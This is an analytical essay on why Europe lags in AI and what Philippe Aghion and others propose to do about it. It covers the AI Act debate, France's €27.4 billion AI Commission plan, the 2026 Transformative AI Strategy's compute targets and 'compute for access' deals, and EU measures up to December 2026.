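The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that strict digital rules do not explain the technology gap between Europe and the US. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she blames the incomplete single market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, a risk-averse culture and Europe's failure to attract enough foreign talent. Meyers cites her article for the conclusion that other factors seem to matter much more than regulation in explaining Europe's poor growth.

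The timing strongly supports her view. Europe missed the IT revolution long before the GDPR. In 2023, the year before the AI Act came into force, venture capitalists put $68 billion into AI in the US, $15 billion in China and $8 billion in the EU, according to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe. Investors may have anticipated the Act, since the Commission had proposed it in 2021, but that can hardly explain why US investment was more than eight times the EU's.

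Even some harsh critics of the Act agree. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the Act a "dog's dinner" but blamed Europe's lag on capital and a fragmented market.

Aghion lists nearly the same causes of the lag as Bradford, and he too puts the single market first. They disagree about what effect the rules have now. Bradford's history does not refute Aghion's worry about market entry, because a law that did not cause the lag can still make it harder to catch up. But if she is right about the causes, a lighter AI Act will achieve little while start-ups still lack money and a large home market.

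Weakening the Act could even make the market more fragmented. As Meyers points out, a single EU law can spare companies from having to comply with different national ones. If the EU stopped regulating AI, some member states would probably write their own laws, and start-ups would again face a new fixed cost in each country. The Act does not fully prevent fragmentation either. Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law, warns in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that member states may add their own requirements to it.

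### What a weaker AI Act would cost

Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe thinks the EU is giving up protection for very little in return. She argues that the Act leaves most AI systems free of heavy duties, and that the documentation it requires gives businesses and consumers a reason to trust AI, which they need before adopting it widely. Weaker rules would leave people less protected from powerful companies and state surveillance. They would also reduce the EU's influence abroad, because other countries have often followed its rules.

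Her argument about trust resembles Aghion's remark to DW that people want protection, and neither of them offers data. Many Europeans already use generative AI even though the high-risk duties do not apply yet, but this shows only that people will use some AI without those duties.

Csernatoni and Aghion agree on more than their tone suggests, since both want public investment, European computing infrastructure and some regulation. They differ on the Act's protections, which she would keep and he would trim to help new firms. She also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors before they begin, which fits what the Silicon Valley investors told Aghion. Amending the law may therefore not be enough if the reputation persists.

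She is less convincing when she says the US leads because of state-backed investment rather than looser rules. The largest sums now come from private companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which better fits Aghion's emphasis on private capital.

Rangone also objects that deregulation can favour incumbents, a point that Aghion's own theory makes hard to dismiss. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have given companies broader grounds to process sensitive personal data in order to correct bias. According to The Regulatory Review, this might have legalised large datasets that companies had built in breach of the rules, and so helped dominant firms at the expense of European rivals. Rangone also criticised the plan to change central rules a few months before they applied, since companies need to know which law to prepare for.

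### The case for much deeper cuts

The opposite criticism is that the EU has barely reduced the real burden. Much of this argument comes from Meyers, although he does not want to scrap the Act. He expects the main cost to come from what the law requires companies to do, rather than from reports and forms. Later deadlines and shorter forms leave most of that cost in place.

Investors also have to guess what the law will cover in future. Hardly any AI companies were profitable when Meyers wrote in 2025, so their backers were counting on returns many years away. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, so a product that was lightly regulated when investors funded it may face heavy regulation by the time it sells.

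Critics also object to the law's design. The Commission wrote its first proposal before ChatGPT was released, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Those rules depend on developers being able to account for how their models were made. Many developers now train models partly on the output of other companies' models, and may be unable to give the assurances the Act requires. A supporter of deeper cuts would conclude that the EU should drop the high-risk category and rely on existing laws against discrimination and unsafe products.

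Aghion shares this side's worry about new firms and its dislike of precaution. But he calls regulation indispensable, thinks some of it can attract customers, and wants more duties for the largest companies. In his theory, incumbents soon dominate a market without such duties.

Existing laws may also protect people less well than supporters of deep cuts assume. If a hiring program rejects an applicant because of her age, she can sue for discrimination, but she first has to find out why she was rejected. The testing and records that the AI Act requires would make the discrimination much easier to prove.

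## What Aghion wants Europe to fund and build

### The AI Commission's plan for France

Aghion's most detailed spending plan is the one he helped write for France. The AI Commission, which he chaired with Anne Bouverot, made 25 recommendations in March 2024 and estimated the cost of each. The total is €27.4 billion over five years, slightly more than the "€5 billion a year" in the summary. The commission estimated this at 0.3% of French public spending.

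| Purpose | € billion over five years |
|---|---|
| Chips suited to AI | 7.7 |
| Digital and AI tools for public services | 5.5 |
| Investment in AI companies and in other firms' use of AI | 3.6 |
| Health data and AI in care | 3.0 |
| Adoption of AI across the economy | 2.6 |
| AI courses in universities and schools | 1.2 |
| Attracting and keeping talent | 1.0 |
| Computing capacity | 1.0 |
| AI tools for teachers and pupils | 1.0 |
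| Everything else | 0.8 |

Public services, health care and school tools take more than a third of the money, so much of the plan is about using AI rather than inventing it. Compute gets only €1 billion because the commissioners expected private companies to build most of the data centres. The state would help with grid connections, give a tax credit to companies that rent computing power in France for research, and guarantee that new centres find users. The guarantee could be expensive if too few customers turn up.

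The commissioners wanted to double public resources for AI research, raise scientists' pay and free them from much of their paperwork. Their changes to data rules would cost little, at €16 million for personal data and €35 million for a system to connect AI developers with the owners of cultural archives.

The commissioners' most ambitious proposals concerned capital. Venture capitalists put $2.8 billion into AI in France in 2022 and $56.8 billion in the US. Allowing for the size of the two economies, the commissioners concluded that France had to at least triple its venture investment in AI. They proposed a €10 billion fund, with €7 billion from companies and €3 billion from the state. In the longer term, they wanted to redirect 0.1% to 0.3% of household savings, or roughly €6 billion to €18 billion, for instance by changing the tax treatment of life insurance.

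The plan was a majority consensus, so Aghion may not have agreed with all of it. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of Mistral, was also a member, and his company would benefit from much of the plan.

France has carried out some of this. Business France, the national investment agency, has published a brochure announcing 35 suitable sites for data centres, some with capacity for a gigawatt of power. In July 2025 the government launched a programme to spread AI through companies. But the Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit office, describes wider adoption as the aim of a phase of French AI policy that began in 2023, so the commission was not solely responsible for the programme.

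There has been less progress on capital. According to the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), investment in French AI came to €2.7 billion in 2024. That is about the same as in 2022 and far short of triple, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same deals.

### His proposals for Europe

Aghion told Johnson that the European Research Council's five-year grants are good but that Europe also needs ten-year ones. He doesn't mention that longer grants free up fewer places each year, so young researchers wait longer unless the budget grows. For example, an agency with €1 billion a year can support 2,000 teams at €500,000 each. It would have 400 openings a year with five-year grants but only 200 with ten-year grants.

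Aghion wants venture capital, insurers and pension funds to invest more in risky companies. Pension funds can leave money in a start-up while it grows because they don't have to pay most of their members for decades. France, however, pays most pensions out of current contributions and has little pension capital to invest. Expanding pension funds would therefore require pension reform as well as new investment rules.

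Investors also need to know what they will recover when a company fails, but bankruptcy law differs between member states. Marlene Schörner of the Jacques Delors Centre told DW that the EU's new Savings and Investment Union is largely a new name for an old plan to integrate capital markets that has had little success.

Aghion's best-known proposal is a European version of DARPA, which helped create the internet and GPS. He doubts that all 27 members would support one, so he suggests that France and Germany start it and let others join. In his conversation with Johnson, he called DARPA and its American counterparts in energy and biotech a form of industrial policy that favours competition. DARPA has a very large customer in the US military, while a Franco-German agency would serve two smaller militaries that often want different equipment.

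He would apply the same approach more widely through a "coalition of the willing" led by Germany and France, and would include the UK for its institutional investors and financial expertise. A small group can pool research money without waiting for the most reluctant government, but it cannot give start-ups the true EU-wide single market that Aghion says Europe lacks. EU law allows nine or more members to cooperate more closely, but a group that included the UK would need a separate agreement.

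Looser limits on state aid could harm the single market. EU law generally forbids subsidies that distort competition unless the European Commission allows them. With fewer limits, a government could support a chip plant or an AI company faster and more generously, but Germany can afford far more of this than Portugal. A start-up in Lisbon might then lose to a subsidised rival in Munich. Aghion, who has researched this problem, answers that governments can design subsidies to increase competition.

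### The evidence from Chinese subsidies

In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Aghion, Cai and four co-authors, including Mathias Dewatripont, Ann Harrison and Patrick Legros, examined all medium and large companies in China from 1998 to 2007. They counted subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs as industrial policy. They measured competition with the Lerner index, the share of a product's price above the cost of making one more unit. If a product sells for €100 and one more unit costs €80 to make, the index is 0.2. In a fiercely competitive market, it is close to zero.

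The economists found that government support raised productivity growth when it went to sectors that were already competitive. It also raised productivity growth when governments used it to increase competition, by spreading it across many firms in a sector or by favouring younger and more productive ones. This is evidence that governments need not choose between industrial policy and competition. It also suggests that if Europe loosens its state aid rules, the money should not all go to one national champion.

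It is much weaker evidence for what Europe should do about AI. China was far behind the technological frontier in those years, and by Aghion's own theory state support is easiest to get right at that stage. The sample leaves out small companies, so it contains few start-ups. Higher productivity in an existing industry is also not the same as a breakthrough. Officials may also have chosen sectors that were about to do well anyway, which is hard to rule out without an experiment.

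The advice to spread money widely may also fail for frontier AI, where a single model can be very expensive to train. If a government divides €10 billion equally among 20 laboratories, each gets €500 million, which may be too little to train a competitive model. The Chinese result fits AI applications much better, because many companies can try those at modest cost.

### The Transformative AI Strategy

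In September 2026 a group of European experts published a far larger plan. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, started the project, according to Nič's Czech commentary *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026). The group's recommendations assume that transformative AI may arrive by 2030, which the group admits is open to dispute. It defines transformative AI as systems that change the economy, science and geopolitics much faster than any earlier technology.

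Aghion was one of 14 members of the Senior Expert Council. According to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), seven research leads did the main drafting, while the council reviewed drafts and gave advice. Council members from outside industry also shared the lead on content, and Privitera settled disagreements. The paper is explicitly "not a consensus document", and contributors need not endorse all of it. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on growth is a tenth of Aghion's, was also on the council.

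Aghion supported the strategy's urgency, saying that the whole Union had to increase its efforts tenfold, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). That is slightly at odds with his preference for a core group. The strategy combines both approaches, with more than 40 recommendations for the EU and its members, including an alliance of willing states. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that this alliance would use Europe's strengths in the supply chain as leverage, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

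The headline target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from about 5% to 15% by 2030. Tripling European capacity would be enough only if the world total stayed the same. If the total doubles, Europe will need six times its present capacity, and to reach that in four years, capacity would have to grow by about 57% a year. If the total quadruples, Europe will need twelve times its present capacity.

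Schnitzer said that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts for data centres by 2030 to avoid depending on foreign powers, and that this requires about €1.3 trillion. That is about €29 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, the total comes to €325 billion a year, or more than 40% of the extra investment that Draghi wanted for the entire EU economy.

The 45 gigawatts also imply that Schnitzer expects the world total to much more than double. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites a McKinsey estimate that Europe's data centres needed about 10 gigawatts for all purposes in 2024 and will need 35 by 2030. Schnitzer's addition alone exceeds that 2030 forecast.

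On present trends, Europe won't come close. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by a group of AI experts, projects Europe's share at 3–5% at the end of the decade.

### Build, secure access or specialise

Nič reports that the strategy's drafters considered a European attempt to build frontier AI and estimated that it would cost about €800 billion over the first three years. That is around €270 billion a year, or roughly 50 times the French plan of 2024. They thought a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option, because a company that spends €50 billion and ends up a year behind has a product few people will pay much for. By their estimate, customers spend a hundred times more on access to American frontier models than on those of a European "fast follower".

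They therefore focus mainly on guaranteeing access to foreign models, through a deal they call "compute for access". American and Chinese AI companies badly need places where they can build data centres quickly. A European country would offer land, power and fast permits. In return, the company would sign a contract giving the country the same access as the company's domestic customers, including to models released only to selected partners. A company that broke the contract could lose its favourable power supply and, in the extreme case, the chips in its data centre.

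Recent events explain why they worry. On 12 June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. In September the EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model after a three-month delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

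A contract would have helped more with the delay than with the restriction, because a company that promises Europe equal treatment still has to obey its own government. The data centres would give Washington a reason to hesitate, because American companies would have tens of billions of euros at stake on European soil. The strength of that reason depends on how many they build. The Europe 2031 group imagines a continent with half of the world's compute, which anyone would hesitate to cut off, but a 15% share would be a much weaker deterrent.

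In May Aghion told DW that Europe should apply AI to its traditional strengths, such as health, where he thinks its data are much better than America's. "We can develop a lot of specialized AI," he said. DW also wrote that Europe may find it hard or even impossible to catch up in large language models, but it isn't clear that Aghion would go so far. Thomas Saueressig, a board member of the software company SAP, made a similar case for AI in manufacturing.

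The AI Commission had already taken this view in 2024, before the strategy, when it recommended "interdependence", halfway between relying on others for everything and trying to make everything at home. France would excel at a few parts of the supply chain and buy the rest. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, similarly advise the EU to make itself indispensable to others instead of seeking independence at every level.

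Specialisation is the cheapest of the three options and the closest to Aghion's own research. He expects most of the growth from AI to come from companies that use it. The strategy he advised on deliberately leaves out how to promote adoption, but he addresses this in his interviews.

But a specialised company still needs a model. If a French start-up builds its diagnostic software on an American one, the supplier can raise the price, withdraw the model or launch a rival product. Aghion's theory predicts that incumbents will behave this way. Open models reduce the danger, because nobody can switch off a copy that a hospital has already downloaded, and the AI Commission wanted France to support them. They are a good answer as long as the best of them are good enough for the job. Medical software is also among the most heavily regulated uses of AI, so although Europe's data give it an advantage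 in the field Aghion has chosen, its rules are a burden there.

Specialisation and access therefore conflict less than they seem to. How much Europe earns from AI depends on applications, but it needs access to keep earning it. The case for paying for access is strongest where a slightly older model is useless, such as in defending against cyberattacks that use the newest one.

Jo Caudron, a writer on technology and geopolitics, rejects the race altogether in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. Caudron argues that Europe needs the most useful models rather than the most powerful, and that no superpower could use AI as a weapon against others without bringing down the world order it depends on. The first point resembles Aghion's, but the second is too optimistic. The restrictions of June 2026 cut off Europeans' access without bringing down that order.

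### Cost, electricity and state failure

Schnitzer accepts that European companies cannot pay the €1.3 trillion for the compute target alone, and wants more investment from abroad. Although the aim is to make Europe independent of foreigners, "compute for access" depends on their money. The foreign company pays for the building, and Europe gains leverage over the company.

A more optimistic reply is that Europe's expensive electricity is not a decisive handicap, because computing earns far more than the electricity costs. *Tomorrow's market today*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts the price of a megawatt-hour in Europe at about €83 in 2025. It calculates that a company that used that electricity to run the newest AI chips and rented them out at Amazon's list prices would earn about 90 times as much.

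At list prices, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in constant use would bring in about €65 billion a year, enough to repay Schnitzer's €29 billion in less than six months. Actual returns are presumably lower, since investors would need no persuading if data centres were that profitable. Large customers probably pay far less than the list price, and chips often stand idle.

The supply of electricity is a bigger problem than its price. The think tank interface describes Europe's grids as among the most constrained in the rich world, with waits of several years for a connection. It likens the electricity demand of xAI's Colossus, a data centre of nearly 300 megawatts, to that of some 250,000 European households. At that rate, 45 gigawatts would match the demand of nearly 40 million households.

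Kapoor (2026) adds in *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* that local people get little in return. One planned German data centre will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ about 120 people. Kapoor doesn't oppose such projects, but would make developers help pay for the grid, add renewable power, and open publicly funded computers to researchers and small firms.

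The strategy offers a partial answer, which is to build where power is cheap, as in France, Scandinavia and Spain, or on old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that already have large grid connections. Reusing a connection avoids the queue for a new one, but the number of old sites such as steelworks is limited.

Governments may also build the wrong thing. The EU wants several "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. In a separate policy brief, interface points out that such a centre usually needs one big customer, often a frontier AI lab, and that Europe has too few labs to fill the planned centres. This is a serious objection to public computing for European model builders, but a weaker one to "compute for access", because the foreign labs would supply the demand.

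Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, finds that the EU hits its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money. The usage guarantees that the AI Commission proposed follow the approach that works, although taxpayers bear the loss if demand fails. Its €10 billion fund relies on companies for 70% of the money, which tends to make such programmes miss their targets.

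### What the EU had adopted by December 2026

The EU has taken steps toward what Aghion wants, but on a much smaller scale. It is setting up 19 "AI Factories" around its supercomputers, and Kapoor puts total European investment in the factories and supercomputers from 2021 to 2027 at €10 billion. At Schnitzer's prices, that would pay for about a third of a gigawatt. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026).

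Much of the rest is still only planned. In June the European Commission presented a "tech sovereignty" package, which The Irish Times' *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles* (2026) welcomed as a shift away from defensive regulation. The planned €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would address the shortage of risk capital, but Gupta warns that it depends on private investors, whom Brussels cannot compel to invest.

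On 30 November an EU envoy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Connecting a new data centre to the grid may take longer than that.
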